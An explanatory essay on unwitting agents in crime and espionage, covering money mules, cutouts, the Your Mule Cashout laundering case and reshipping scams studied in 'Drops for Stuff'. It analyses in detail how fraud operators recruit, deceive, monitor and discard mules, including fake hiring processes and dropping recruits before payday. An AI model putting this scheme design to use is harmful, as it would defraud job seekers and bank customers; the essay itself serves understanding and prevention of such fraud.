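# Unwitting agents: money mules, cutouts and fake job recruitment

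## What an unwitting agent is and why anyone would want one

An unwitting agent is someone who carries out a task without knowing its real nature or whom it serves. Fraud gangs use such people to move stolen money and goods, and intelligence services use them to carry things, pass messages and gather information. The *hidden employer* is the person, group, state or system that the work really serves and that conceals this from the recruit. The recruit often deals only with a *handler*, who gives instructions on the hidden employer's behalf.

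In a typical case, someone out of work answers an online advertisement for a remote job handling a company's payments, and is hired. Money arrives in the new employee's own bank account, and a manager asks them to send it to another account, minus a commission. Thieves took the money from a stranger's account, and the company does not exist. The employee is a *money mule*, a person who receives stolen money and passes it on. FDIC OIG's *Public Service Alert*, a warning from the inspector general of the agency that insures American bank deposits, lists remote work as a "rebates or payments processor" among common lures.

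The thief needs the mule because of the way banks reverse payments. A transfer out of a hacked account is traceable, and the bank can claw it back once the victim complains. A wire to a foreign account is much harder to recall, but most banks want the customer to turn up in person or confirm it by phone, and a thief with a stolen password can't easily do either. The mule receives the reversible payment and makes the irreversible one. Florêncio and Herley (2016), in *Phishing and Money Mules*, work through a transfer of $100 with a 10% commission:

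| | Before the victim notices | After the victim notices |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | −$100 | $0 |
| Bank | $0 | $0 |
| Mule | +$10 | −$90 |
| Thief | +$90 | +$90 |

The second column follows from Regulation E, a US Federal Reserve rule that caps a customer's loss from an unauthorised transfer at $50 if the customer reports it within two days of discovering it. The bank repays the victim and takes the $100 back from the mule, who has already sent $90 abroad, so the thief's $90 in effect comes from the mule. The table is only an illustration, and if the mule has no savings, the bank may never recover the money. But it shows a reason other than loyalty for wanting ignorant recruits, which is that hardly anyone who understood the arithmetic and meant to go on using a bank would do the job for $10.

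### A bargain no court will uphold

A thief whose mule keeps the money can't call the police or sue, unlike an honest firm whose bookkeeper steals from it. In European private law, neither party to a void contract can demand performance or damages for non-performance, according to *Illegality of Contracts*, in the *Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law*. Some civil codes, including Germany's, still keep a Roman principle that when both parties are equally disgraceful, the one holding the goods is in the better position. American courts traditionally help neither party to an illegal contract, according to *General Perspectives on Illegality*, an open textbook chapter from LibreTexts.

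The recruit can therefore *defect* by keeping the money or goods, informing the authorities, or walking away. *Enforcement* is whatever makes an agent do as agreed, and people who cannot use the courts find other kinds. LibreTexts gives the example of a hired killer, who is not deterred by having no legal claim to his fee because his own methods of collecting it are more effective than a lawsuit. However, all of these alternatives to the courts have drawbacks.

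Pay is the simplest incentive for a mule to forward the money. Mules generally get a flat fee or a percentage, as Cresswell notes in *What You Should Know About Money Mules*. Suppose a mule gets 10%, cares only about money and expects no consequences for stealing. Forwarding the first transfer is then more profitable than keeping it only if the mule expects to handle more than ten transfers of the same size. Few mule accounts are likely to last long, since any victim may report the fraud. The hidden employer can offer a bigger cut or send smaller sums, but either one reduces the profit.

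Threats work on people within reach, but they have drawbacks. In *A matter of mistrust*, an article in the magazine of Canada's federal police, the RCMP, the organised-crime sociologist Paolo Campana explains that violence attracts attention, makes associates nervous and, above a certain level, can leave an organisation unable to function. Reputation works less well among criminals than in ordinary trade, because news of who cheated whom spreads poorly and is often wrong. Kinship works better, because relatives have a stake in the group's future and the group knows where to find their families. In the Sicilian Mafia war of 1982–84, killers murdered eight relatives of the mafioso Tommaso Buscetta, including two sons and a brother, although none had any role in the Mafia. However, a family can supply only a limited number of recruits.

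Shared guilt may bind people even more tightly. Campana and Varese (2013), in *Cooperation in criminal organizations*, treat it as a form of hostage-taking, in which a man who has committed violence is less likely to inform on an associate who could report him for it. They tested the idea on police phone intercepts from a Camorra clan near Naples (about 1,400 contacts among 51 members) and a Russian Mafia group in Rome (295 contacts among 22 members). Pairs who shared information about violent acts were in touch more often, even over tasks that needed no violence, such as laundering money, and the effect was stronger than that of blood ties. Two groups are a small sample, and people may share violent secrets because they already work closely together. Even so, the result suggests a disadvantage of using unwitting agents, since a recruit who believes the job is honest has no guilty secret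 for the handler to hold over him.

An unwitting recruit also has less to fear from the police. CBS News describes a man who met a fraudster who was posing online as an Army captain overseas. The fraudster talked him into receiving $10,000, withdrawing it in small amounts and sending it to a woman in Texas. The FBI gives mules it judges unwitting a stern warning, and they generally avoid prosecution. But the FDIC's Office of Inspector General warns that mules can be prosecuted and made to repay victims' losses. That risk might frighten a mule into keeping quiet, but only after the mule finds out what the job was.

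### Three things a recruit may not know

Recruits may not know what they are doing, whom it serves, or what larger plan it belongs to, and they can know one of these without knowing the others. The *Counterintelligence Glossary* (2014), a US collection of official terms, defines a witting person as one who knows a fact and is "also aware of its connection to intelligence activities". By this definition, someone who knows exactly what they are doing is still unwitting if they don't know that it is connected to intelligence activities.

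Four kinds of recruit show the differences:

| Recruit | What the act is | Whom it serves | The larger plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwitting money mule | Takes it for ordinary payment work | Believes in a company or partner that is invented | Knows nothing of the theft |
| Cutout | May or may not know what passes through | Deals with a contact on each side, perhaps no further | Usually unknown |
| False-flag recruit | Knows it is secret and probably illegal | Wrong about the country, service or cause | Mistaken, because the purpose depends on the employer |
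| Cell member | Knows their own part | Usually knows the cause, seldom the people at the top | Unknown beyond their own part |

A *cutout* is an intermediary placed between two parties so that neither can identify the other. The International Spy Museum's *Language of Espionage* describes one as a mechanism or person that creates a "compartment". A cutout can be fully witting and still do the job, because the arrangement depends mostly on the ignorance of the two parties, each of whom can name only the cutout.

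*False-flag recruitment* means recruiting an agent by pretending to act for a different country, service or cause. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* uses the broader term "false flag" for any deliberate misrepresentation of motives or identity. The recruit may know that handing over documents is a crime and be mistaken only about who will read them.

Cell members know only their own part of an operation because the work is divided that way, a practice called *compartmentalisation*. The CIA defines it as limiting information to people with a "need-to-know", and government offices do this every day without deceiving anyone. Cell members are generally aware that they haven't been told everything, whereas a money mule doesn't realise anything is missing, having been told a false story in place of the missing facts.

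This matters for enforcement because the three kinds of ignorance protect the hidden employer against different risks. A recruit who misunderstands the act has no reason to object to it or ask for danger money. One who doesn't know the employer has little to tell the police. If members know only their own parts, a single arrest exposes less of the plan, though they may also coordinate worse, a trade-off that economists have modelled formally. Only ignorance of the act makes the job look honest. Cell members know that the work is illicit, so somebody still has to motivate them with pay, fear or conviction. With false-flag recruits, the deception can create that conviction, because they are devoted to the pretended cause and don't need wages or threats.

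### Degrees of knowing

FDIC OIG divides mules into those who know the money comes from crime and those who don't. *Money Mules*, a guide from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), lists three groups: the unwitting, who believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner; the witting, who ignore warning signs or are wilfully blind; and the complicit, who understand their role and may advertise their services or recruit others. The FBI's use of "witting" is confusing because a *witting agent* is ordinarily someone who knows the task is illicit, whether or not they know the hidden employer. That describes the FBI's complicit mule better than its witting one.

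The FBI's middle group also combines two states of mind that a handler would want to tell apart. A suspicious recruit has noticed something odd, perhaps that the payments come from unrelated strangers, but hasn't decided what it means and may still ring the bank. *Wilful blindness*, for which criminal courts have their own tests, means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. A wilfully blind recruit is arguably the best kind for the hidden employer, because they ask no awkward questions and by now have something to lose.

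People mostly move along this scale toward greater knowledge. According to IC3, witting mules, in the FBI's sense, generally begin as unwitting ones. Banks can contribute to this change by alerting mules to what they are doing. Florêncio and Herley mention that Chase made customers sign a form stating that they were not forwarding money for a third party, and a mule who read it would probably suspect that something was wrong. Prosecutors and police also respond differently depending on how much the mule knew, according to NAAG, the association of US state attorneys general.

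A hidden employer who relies on an agent's ignorance can therefore expect the agent to become less useful over time. IC3 also warns that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence, or attack them, if the mules stop working. The warning gives no figures, so it can't show how common the threats are, but it suggests that some employers go back to older methods, such as threats, when mules no longer believe the story.

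### The claim, and four questions

According to a U.S. Department of Justice booklet, unwitting money mules act out of trust that the job or romance is real. This suggests that someone who thinks a job is honest has no reason to betray it, so the hidden employer needs no enforcement. If that is right, deception solves the problem of betrayal, which mafias handle through murder and family ties.

One reason for doubt is that people steal from honest employers too, so a false job does not make the recruit trustworthy. Florêncio and Herley point out that too much money at once may tempt a mule to give up future commissions and keep it all, discovering only later that the bank wants it back. When a recruit does behave honestly, it may be because a real company could sue or report a theft. The hidden employer can do neither, but the recruit doesn't know that, so the threat of enforcement can still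 deter theft.

A driver who doesn't know there are drugs in the car has no wish to cheat the traffickers, but can still be unreliable and might, for example, lend the car to a relative. This problem came up in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Diaz v. United States* (2024). In August 2020 border officers found just over 54 pounds of methamphetamine, with an estimated retail value of $368,550, in the doors of a car that Delilah Diaz was driving into the United States from Mexico. She claimed not to know it was there, which lawyers call the "blind mule" defence. Andrew Flood, a Homeland Security agent, testified for the prosecution that in most circumstances the driver knows. He explained that traffickers who use an unknowing driver cannot guarantee where the drugs will end up, or that they will arrive at all, and must then get them back out of the car without anyone noticing.

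Flood conceded under cross-examination that traffickers sometimes use unknowing couriers. An investigator would also be unlikely to know about couriers who never learned what they carried and were never caught. The justices ruled only that the jury could hear Flood's opinion, and did not decide whether it was correct. Diaz's own story is not a counterexample, because after her conviction she admitted inventing the boyfriend who had supposedly lent her the car. Still, the testimony offers a plausible reason why unwitting agents might be better suited to small, repeatable jobs than to carrying a single valuable load.

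Whether the claim holds depends on the details of actual operations, and four questions bring them out:

1. What did the hidden employer conceal: the act, the party it served, the larger plan, or some mixture?
2. What kept the recruit working? It might be wages, affection, fear, a cause, or just the belief that this was a normal job.
3. What could the recruit still do wrong while believing the story? Theft is one possibility, and so are blunders, gossip and resignation.
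4. How did the arrangement end, and who bore the loss?

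## Your Mule Cashout: a fake employer with 15,000 recruits

Your Mule Cashout, or YMCO, was a criminal group that laundered money for hackers by hiring people to work for companies it had invented. It operated from 2007 until 2014 and recruited more than 15,000 money mules, who thought they had found ordinary jobs. On 8 October 2026 one of its leaders, Oleg Korniev, a 42-year-old citizen of both Russia and Ukraine, pleaded guilty in a federal court in North Carolina. YMCO also relied on people who knew the work was illegal, and it treated them quite differently from the mules. The case therefore allows a rough comparison between keeping workers ignorant and other ways of controlling them.

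### How the fake job worked

YMCO's customers were hackers who had broken into American bank accounts and wanted the money moved abroad. YMCO did this for a commission, according to Voice of America's summary of the Justice Department's statement on the plea.

Dark Reading's *Ukrainian National Extradited from Poland to Face Charges* (2015) reproduces a Justice Department press release about an earlier indictment of four members. Prosecutors alleged that the group built websites for fake companies, sent spam emails advertising jobs, and put anyone who replied through what looked like a normal hiring process. Reddick's *Leader of vast money mule operation that laundered cybercriminal proceeds pleads guilty* (2026) reports that this process included an employment test, a contract and a review of company policies. Applicants also had to upload their bank details to the fake company's website.

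The money then travelled as follows:

1. Hackers used malware to get into a bank account, usually one belonging to an American company.
2. They transferred money from it to a mule's personal account.
3. The mule withdrew the money and wired it abroad, mostly to Eastern Europe, through Western Union or MoneyGram.
4. A "cash-out contractor" collected it there, kept a cut and delivered the rest to YMCO.
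5. YMCO took its commission and passed the remainder to the hackers.

The mules believed that the incoming payments came from businesses and that the people collecting the money were the company's overseas partners. They knew which physical acts they were performing but were wrong about what those acts amounted to and whom they served.

WSOC-TV in Charlotte, North Carolina, reported that the scheme preyed on stay-at-home parents, people with disabilities and others who wanted to work from home. Tom Bartholomy, president of the local Better Business Bureau, told the station that such people already have limited options outside the home, and that an offer like this looks like the answer to their prayers. They have a strong reason to want the job to be real, and perhaps to overlook anything odd about it.

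The test and the contract probably made the company look genuine and also discouraged mules from keeping the money. A mule who had signed a contract and handed over bank details had more reason to fear that the company would call the police if money went missing. This is a guess about the mules' motives, because the coverage doesn't include their own stories.

### Paid contractors, unpaid mules

Cybernews' *International money-laundering gang recruited 15,000 money mules to funnel hackers’ cash* reports that the mules were never paid. Neither VOA nor Reddick mentions this, so the claim comes from a single press account, although Cybernews drew on court documents. Many mules in other schemes take a commission out of each transfer. If Cybernews is right, YMCO must have had its mules forward the full amount and wait for wages it never paid.

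That would have been quite easy to get away with for a while. Most employers pay in arrears, so a new employee who has worked for two weeks without wages has no particular reason to be suspicious. By payday the mule's bank may well have discovered the fraud and closed the account, at which point the mule is no longer useful. (Gangs that use unwitting people to forward parcels exploit the same delay.)

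Other mule recruiters at least promised a fee. The U.S. Department of Justice accused a man named Musienko, who ran a separate network, of hiring "Financial Assistants" for front companies such as Vita Finance AG and offering them about 5% of each overseas transfer. At that rate, YMCO's mules would have earned about $500,000 in total on $10 million, or roughly $33 per recruit. Not paying such a fee therefore saved YMCO a worthwhile sum, but the average mule would have earned very little even from an operator who paid as promised.

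YMCO needed ordinary personnel management for the people who knew what its business was. Cybernews reports that Korniev hired, fired and rewarded employees according to their performance. These were presumably YMCO's own staff, since the mules got no rewards. Viktor Chostak, one of the four members in the earlier indictment, allegedly recruited and managed the people who oversaw the mules, and worked with programmers on the group's online systems.

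The cash-out contractors also knew, according to prosecutors, who described the people receiving the mules' wires as fellow conspirators. In a later indictment, they alleged that Serghei Tomuz, a Moldovan, ran the team that collected the money in his country. The US court terminated his case in May 2026, and Reddick reports no conviction.

It makes sense that YMCO gave the contractors a cut but not the mules, because the contractors were better placed to steal from it. A contractor who had collected the money in Eastern Europe held cash that no American bank could take back. He also knew that YMCO could not sue or report him, because the money was stolen. If he disappeared with it, he could probably keep it. If a mule did the same, the bank would likely reclaim the money as soon as the victim complained. Fear or friendship may also have helped keep the contractors honest, but the published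 accounts mention only the cut.

### Where the press accounts disagree

The 15,000 recruits were probably all US residents, and any mules in Europe and Australia would be additional. VOA places all 15,000 in the United States, as does Rothauser (2026) in *Cybercrime Laundering Leader Pleads Guilty In $10M Scheme*, who attributes the figure to federal prosecutors. Reddick writes that YMCO set up mules in the United States, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and Australia, which could mean that the 15,000 were spread over all five countries. However, Cybernews describes the operations in the other four countries as similar schemes that YMCO allegedly ran alongside the American one.

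When the four earlier defendants were sentenced in 2018, WSOC-TV reported that all 15,000 recruits lived in towns across North and South Carolina. That would be about one in every thousand people in the two states. The case was before a court in Charlotte, and the station probably mistook a national total for a local one.

The accounts also differ on where Korniev was arrested. Reddick writes that it was in North Carolina in December 2025. VOA says it was in Georgia, and that he has agreed to give up the money seized there. VOA almost certainly means the country, not the US state, because it lists Georgian law enforcement, including the prosecutor's office, and the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs among the FBI's partners in the investigation. Their involvement would be strange if the FBI had found him in North Carolina. Reddick may have mistaken Korniev's arrival in the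 American court system for his arrest.

### What the figures add up to

The Justice Department's total for the whole organisation is at least $10 million, which hackers took from more than 750 American bank accounts. In his plea agreement, Korniev admitted that he intended to launder more than $9.7 million and did launder at least $7 million. He also accepted that YMCO caused losses of more than $14.7 million. The press accounts don't explain why the losses are so much higher than the sum laundered. The losses may include stolen money that the hackers moved by other routes.

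Simple division gives the following:

| Ratio | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Laundered per recruit | $10 million ÷ 15,000 | about $667 |
| Laundered per hacked account | $10 million ÷ 750 | about $13,300 |
| Recruits per hacked account | 15,000 ÷ 750 | 20 |
| New recruits per week over seven years | 15,000 ÷ 364 | about 41 |
| Share of Korniev's intended sum that got through | $7 million ÷ $9.7 million | about 72% |

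All the inputs are round minimums ("more than", "at least"), so the true ratios could be higher or lower than these.

The $667 average is also a poor guide to what a typical mule did. If each working mule had moved $5,000, then 2,000 people could have handled the whole $10 million, and the other 13,000 would have gone through the hiring process without moving any money. Some of them might have become suspicious and dropped out, and YMCO might never have sent work to others. The average would be the same if all 15,000 had forwarded one small payment each. These possibilities imply very different things about how well the deception worked, and the published totals don't show which is correct.

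The other 28%, or about $2.7 million, could have failed to arrive for many reasons, so the 72% is not a reliable measure of the mules' loyalty. A bank might have blocked a transfer before the mule could withdraw it, or a mule might have been slow, got the recipient's name wrong, asked the bank an innocent question or kept the money. Contractors could also have stolen some of it. The figures come from a plea agreement, in which the two sides settle on amounts for the purpose of sentencing, and nobody has published a comparable figure for a network whose mules knew what they were doing. Still, a large majority of the intended money got through a workforce that was reportedly unpaid, which would be hard to explain if the mules had understood the job.

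### Why hackers would pay for mules

Hackers who already controlled a bank account still gave up part of the proceeds to use YMCO because, as Florêncio and Herley explain, a stolen password generally allows only transfers that a bank can reverse.

The mule's own wire is different because a real customer deliberately sends money in their own name, and only the reason for sending it is false. The mule's ignorance helps the scheme, since an employee who believes the company is real can answer a clerk's questions without lying.

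Under YMCO's reported terms, the mule in the $100 example would forward the whole $100, get no commission, and end up owing $100 instead of $90.

### Mules as the bottleneck

Florêncio and Herley conclude that mules, not passwords, limit how much thieves can steal. Suppose hackers have the passwords to 1,000 accounts containing $10,000 each, or $10 million in total. If they have 100 mules, and each can forward $5,000 before the bank closes the mule's account, the hackers can get out at most $500,000. They could double that by recruiting another 100 mules, but not by stealing more passwords.

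Mules are also harder to stockpile than passwords. A hacker can steal passwords in bulk with software and keep them until they are needed. A mule takes time to recruit and instruct, and often can't be used again after the first victim complains, because the stolen money can be traced to the mule's own account. If this is right, protecting passwords does little to reduce theft until passwords become scarcer than mules, and making mules harder to recruit would be more effective.

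YMCO had twenty recruits for every hacked account, but mules may still have been the bottleneck. The 750 accounts are only those from which money was taken, and hackers may have held many more passwords that they never used for lack of a mule. The 15,000 recruits include everyone YMCO took on over seven years, not the number available on a given day. A business that hires about forty people a week for seven years probably loses them nearly as fast, which is roughly what one would expect if mules were the bottleneck. But the numbers would be the same if YMCO had recruited far more people than it needed because spam was cheap. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how many recruits were ready to work at a time and how many hackers YMCO turned away.

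YMCO's existence as a separate business is somewhat better evidence. Hackers gave it a share of what they stole, and Musienko's network also offered its mules to other criminals as a service. A specialist who runs fake companies, screens applicants and manages staff is evidently selling something that takes work to produce, although people do pay for things they could easily do themselves.

YMCO's mules worked for nothing, even though mules were valuable and in short supply. Scarce workers can ordinarily hold out for higher wages, but these mules thought they were doing simple clerical work from home, for which there are plenty of applicants. They also didn't ask for extra pay for running a serious risk, because they didn't know about it. The profit from their scarcity therefore went to YMCO and its customers. The mules' ignorance gave them free labour as well as loyalty.

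### When too much money arrives

Florêncio and Herley's warning about sending a mule too much at once can be quantified. The smallest payment that even a trusting mule would keep instead of forwarding depends on how much the mule expects to earn by staying in the job.

Suppose a mule earns a 10% commission, usually receives $1,000 at a time and expects eighteen more such payments after the current one. Forwarding the current $1,000 earns the mule $100 now and $1,800 later, which is more than the $1,000 from keeping it and losing the job. If $5,000 arrives instead, forwarding it earns $500 now and the same $1,800 later, so a mule who cares only about money will keep the $5,000.

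More generally, let *B* be the payment, *c* the commission rate and *F* the future commissions that the mule expects. Keeping the money pays better when

*B* > *cB* + *F*, or *B* > *F* / (1 − *c*).

In the example *F* is $1,800 and *c* is 10%, so the threshold is $2,000. A lower commission reduces the threshold. At Musienko's 5%, with the same eighteen payments to come, a mule who forwarded the usual $1,000 would earn only $950 from current and future commissions combined, so even a routine payment would be worth stealing.

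Real mules don't care only about money. Conscience and fear of the police both raise the threshold, by an amount that nobody has measured.

The obvious defence is to send small amounts. YMCO's hackers laundered an average of about $13,300 per account, and if no mule could be trusted with more than $2,000, a theft of that size would need at least seven transfers. That would be another reason to recruit far more mules than there were accounts to rob, which would raise the cost of hiring and managing them. The press accounts don't give the size of individual transfers, so it isn't clear whether YMCO worked this way.

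A mule who keeps the money will probably lose it when the bank reverses the transfer, and a mule who knew this would have little reason to steal. But YMCO could hardly have told its mules this without admitting that the money was stolen, so theft looked more profitable to them than it was. By the time a mule learns about the reversal, the bank has the money back, and both the mule and YMCO's customers have lost it.

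### When the victim is a company

The $100 example may not apply to YMCO, because Regulation E, the rule that guarantees bank customers their money back, protects only accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes. The hackers who used YMCO stole primarily from companies, according to the Justice Department's 2015 press release.

Most electronic payments from American business accounts fall under different rules, set out in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Broadly, a company may have to bear the loss from a fraudulent transfer if it had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure with its bank and the bank followed that procedure in good faith. A small firm whose employee opened a malicious email attachment could therefore lose its money permanently.

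The table reworks the $100 example for a mule who forwards the whole sum and is not paid. It leaves out wire fees, the $50 or so that a careless household might have to cover, and how the criminals divide the proceeds.

| What happens after discovery | Victim | Bank | Mule | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household account; the bank recovers the money from the mule | $0 | $0 | −$100 | +$100 |
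| Household account; the mule has no money left | $0 | −$100 | $0 | +$100 |
| Company account; the mule has no money left and the bank is not liable | −$100 | $0 | $0 | +$100 |

The criminals get $100 in every row, so the objection affects Florêncio and Herley's conclusion about who really loses the money but mostly doesn't affect their explanation of what mules are for. Even where a company has no right to a refund, its bank can ask the mule's bank to return whatever is left in the account, so the hackers still needed someone to withdraw the money before that happened.

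It is also unclear whether the mules were necessary. Some companies regularly send wires from their own computers, and a hacker inside such an account could in principle try to send the money straight abroad. YMCO's customers paid for mules instead, presumably because they thought a bank was less likely to stop a domestic payment to an individual than a sudden wire to Eastern Europe. The published accounts don't discuss their reasons.

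In YMCO's case, the loss probably fell on a mix of companies, banks and mules. The people the scheme targeted, such as parents at home and people with disabilities, may not have had much in savings for a bank to recover. That would have shifted more of the loss to the companies and banks. The $14.7 million in Korniev's plea agreement is a total, which the press accounts don't break down.

### How it ended

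A mule who discovered the fraud could give the police little more than the fake company's name, its website, and the name of whoever was supposed to collect the money abroad. The mule no longer had a reason to protect YMCO, although some mules in other cases have carried on after a warning. YMCO could lose mules this way every week and replace them, and it lasted about seven years.

Members who knew more about the scheme were in more danger of prosecution. Poland extradited Chostak to the United States in December 2015. He, Alexey Marchenko, Oleksandr Kharchenko and Oksana Rabutska pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and in 2018 received prison sentences of 37 to 63 months. According to Reddick, Korniev was arrested nearly nine years after his indictment. The published reports credit years of work by the FBI but don't explain how it identified the leaders, so it is unclear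 whether a mule's complaint helped.

Korniev pleaded guilty to charges including money laundering, conspiracy to commit computer fraud and aggravated identity theft, and he faces between two and fifty years in prison. He has agreed to repay the victims in full. It is unclear whether those victims include mules whose banks made them pay back money they had already sent abroad.

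## Reshipping scams: parcel forwarders dropped before payday

A *reshipping mule*, whom criminals call a *drop*, receives goods bought with stolen cards and forwards them, usually abroad. PINs and limits on cash advances make it hard to turn a stolen card number into cash, so the thief buys phones and laptops instead. Many American retailers no longer ship to Russia, so the thief has the shop deliver to an American home, where the mule posts the goods on.

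Like the mules in Your Mule Cashout, most of these recruits thought they had found work-from-home jobs. But their employers logged every parcel, and researchers obtained some of the logs, so there is much better evidence about how long the recruits lasted and how closely anyone watched them.

*Drops for Stuff* (Hao, Borgolte and colleagues, 2015) was the first large study of reshipping scams. It analysed records from seven reshipping websites between 2010 and 2015, including parcel logs, postage labels, mules' identity papers and messages. The team, which included an FBI agent and the security journalist Brian Krebs, worked with the FBI and the US Postal Inspection Service. Law enforcement supplied the cities where mules lived, but the websites' records came from "concerned citizens" who shared them anonymously, according to the team's slides for a talk. The seven sites may not be typical,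 because they are the ones whose data somebody managed to obtain.

### How a parcel travels

Two parties act as the hidden employer in these schemes. An *operator* runs the website, recruits the mules and rents them out to *card thieves*, whom the criminals call "stuffers". The mule deals with the operator, but the goods go to the card thief.

One of the parcels in the records contained a PlayStation 4. Filling in the usual procedure around its invoice and label gives this sequence:

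1. A card thief uses a stolen card to buy the console from Walmart for $399, giving the mule's address but the cardholder's name.
2. Walmart ships it to the mule, who has seen on the operator's website that it is coming.
3. The mule opens the box, photographs the invoice and the contents, and repacks them.
4. The operator or the thief sends the mule a prepaid label addressed to Moscow. It carries a false sender's name and describes the contents as a used console worth $90.
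5. The mule posts the parcel, and the thief sells the console and pays the operator.

Hao and colleagues estimate that the thief could resell the console for at least $300 and clear at least $100.

Mules had good reason to be suspicious. The parcels arrived in strangers' names and left under invented ones, and this customs form declared less than a quarter of the invoice price. Nobody has counted how many mules noticed. In a 2023 reply to a reader, Krebs said his impression was that most want easy money and don't ask many questions. If he is right, many of them are closer to wilful blindness than to innocence.

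### Parcels and revenue

Four of the sites left usable parcel logs:

| Site | Period | Parcels | Mules | Card thieves | Estimated parcels per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 months, 2014–15 | 1,960 | incomplete | 49 | 1,911 |
| B | 9 months, 2013–14 | 1,493 | incomplete | 71 | 3,541 |
| C | 9 months, 2014–15 | 5,996 | 881 | 108 | 9,009 |
| F | 2 months, 2011 | 991 | 53 | 41 | 6,673 |

Site C, the largest, handled more than twenty parcels a day, or nearly seven per mule over the nine months. Apple products made up 57% of them.

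The yearly estimates come from each site's parcel serial numbers, which Hao and colleagues plotted against time and fitted with a straight line. The lines for A and C reach parcel zero on the dates the sites' web addresses were registered, which suggests that the method works. It works less well for a site that is closing down. Site B seems to have stopped at slightly over 2,000 parcels, so it probably never handled the estimated 3,541 in a year.

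Multiplying the number of parcels by average prices gave totals ranging from $1.8 million a year for site A to $7.3 million for site C. These totals are the retail value of the goods, although they are often called revenue. The operator and the card thieves had to share that value.

The team's estimate for the whole industry, $1.8 billion a year, is much shakier. It uses a method that biologists use to count fish: catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Here the "fish" were cardholders. Over seven months, thieves using site A defrauded 761 cardholders and thieves using site C defrauded 3,569, and three people appeared on both lists. This gives

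761 × 3,569 ÷ 3 × 12/7 ≈ 1.55 million cardholders a year.

At an average loss of $1,157 each, the total is about $1.8 billion.

The estimate depends heavily on those three people. With six matches, the total would be $900 million. If the number of matches is a matter of chance, the 95% range is roughly $600 million to $8.7 billion. The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. But a bank may well cancel a card after the first fraud, before a thief can use it through a second site, which would make matches too rare and the estimate too high. A total of $1.8 billion would require nearly 250 sites as big as C, or more than forty handling 50,000 parcels a year, which is about the most that Hao and colleagues had heard of any site handling.

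### Thirty days

Operators dropped mules after about a month, just before their first pay was due. On site A, a new mule typically received a parcel within a few days of signing up. About 30 days later the parcels stopped, and the operator moved on to a new batch of recruits.

Messages between the operators and the mules show how this happened. One mule asked on day 2 when the first pay cheque would come. On day 30 the mule asked what time on Monday the money would arrive, and the operator promised it by the end of that day. The mule kept posting parcels. On day 35 the mule asked again, and the operator said all the remaining packages had to go out first. On day 36 the mule asked once more and got no answer.

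The chart of working lives covers only about fifty mules, all from site A. The evidence that mules went unpaid is broader. Hao and colleagues had nearly 14,000 messages from three sites, and although several mules complained about missing pay, no message showed that anyone had received any. This isn't proof, since a satisfied mule might have had no reason to write, but other sources agree. IT World Canada reports that researchers at Hewlett-Packard Enterprise, who studied reshipping for six months from August 2015, found that mules were "almost never paid". A fraud helpline run by AARP, the American organisation for older people, commented on a post about the Hao study on Bentham's Gaze, a security research blog. The helpline said that it often speaks to reshipping mules and that they don't get paid.

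An operator might also set a 30-day limit because cardholders usually spot a fraud within a month, after which a shop may connect it with the mule's address. But an operator worried about the address would be unlikely to still be sending parcels through it on day 35 while stalling about pay.

The operators could not easily have afforded to pay. Site A promised mules $2,500 a month. On site C, where the average parcel was worth about $825, each mule forwarded about $5,600 worth of goods. If the operator took 50%, the top rate on site A, it would have earned $2,800 per mule. A $2,500 salary would have left $300 for advertising, running the website and profit. But an operator who pays nothing can advertise whatever wage attracts the most applicants.

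The promise of wages also discouraged theft, as expected commissions do for a money mule. Even a selfish mule who expects $2,500 in wages does better by forwarding an $825 parcel than by keeping it. Because wages were due in arrears, the mule believed the company owed more each week, and so expected to lose more by quitting.

The deception could not have lasted much beyond the first payday, since a mule who hasn't been paid by then has good reason to doubt the job is real. By replacing everyone each month, the operator always had staff who hadn't yet found out, but had to recruit constantly. Hao and colleagues suggest that operators looked for people who were out of work, but their evidence is thin. Of the ten states with the most mules per head, six had unemployment above the national average and four below. Hewlett-Packard Enterprise's researchers often found mules in low-income areas.

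### How the operators watched their mules

A reshipping mule is more likely than a money mule to get away with theft, because a bank can't take back a stolen iPhone. The operators didn't rely on the mules' belief that the job was real to keep them from stealing.

Their logs recorded two tracking numbers for each parcel, one from the shop to the mule and one from the mule to the thief. An operator could therefore see that a laptop had reached a house in Georgia and had not left it. The prepaid label determined where the parcel would go, and the mule didn't have to pay postage that the operator would then have to refund.

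Hao and colleagues think that the mules' photographs were mainly a check on the card thieves. Some operators charged a percentage of the item's value, so a thief could save money by declaring a MacBook as something cheaper. The mule, unaware of the fraud, had no reason to lie, so the operator could rely on the photograph to show what the item was.

The operators also policed the thieves to keep the mules ignorant. Thieves used to buy postage labels with stolen cards. When shipping companies began checking more carefully, post office clerks started asking mules where their labels had come from, and the mules grew suspicious. Some operators then banned these labels, fined thieves up to $1,000 for using them, and threatened to expose offenders publicly if a post office refused a parcel. The mules' ignorance reduced the need to control them, but maintaining it required enforcing rules against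 the thieves.

Mules could contact the operator only through the website's message system, while card thieves often had other ways to get in touch, such as the chat services ICQ and Jabber. To dismiss a mule, the operator deleted the mule's account, which left the mule with nobody to complain to.

Applicants also had to upload copies of passports or driving licences, employment records and sometimes social security numbers. Like the paperwork at Your Mule Cashout, this requirement probably made the job look genuine and discouraged theft.

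### When a mule kept the goods

Some mules kept the parcels. Hao and colleagues don't say how many, but it happened often enough that the operators had standing rules for it. They marked unreliable mules as "problematic". If an unmarked mule kept a parcel, the operator either shipped the thief's next parcel free or paid the thief up to 15% of the item's value, which is at most about $124 on an $825 parcel. If the authorities seized the parcel, the thief got nothing, because the operators classed this as an "act of God".

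The operators also gave the thieves the mule's identity papers. Under their agreement, a thief who lost a parcel could use the papers to find the mule, or to open credit cards and bank accounts in the mule's name. This could apply even when the mule had stolen nothing and the police had arrived first. The mules presumably didn't know about the arrangement, so it can't have deterred them from stealing, and the papers worked more like collateral for the thief.

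Thieves could pay a higher fee for exclusive use of a mule. In a snapshot of 47 mules on site A, eight each worked for only one thief. Hao and colleagues presume that such mules were more reliable, and they were also less exposed to other thieves' mistakes.

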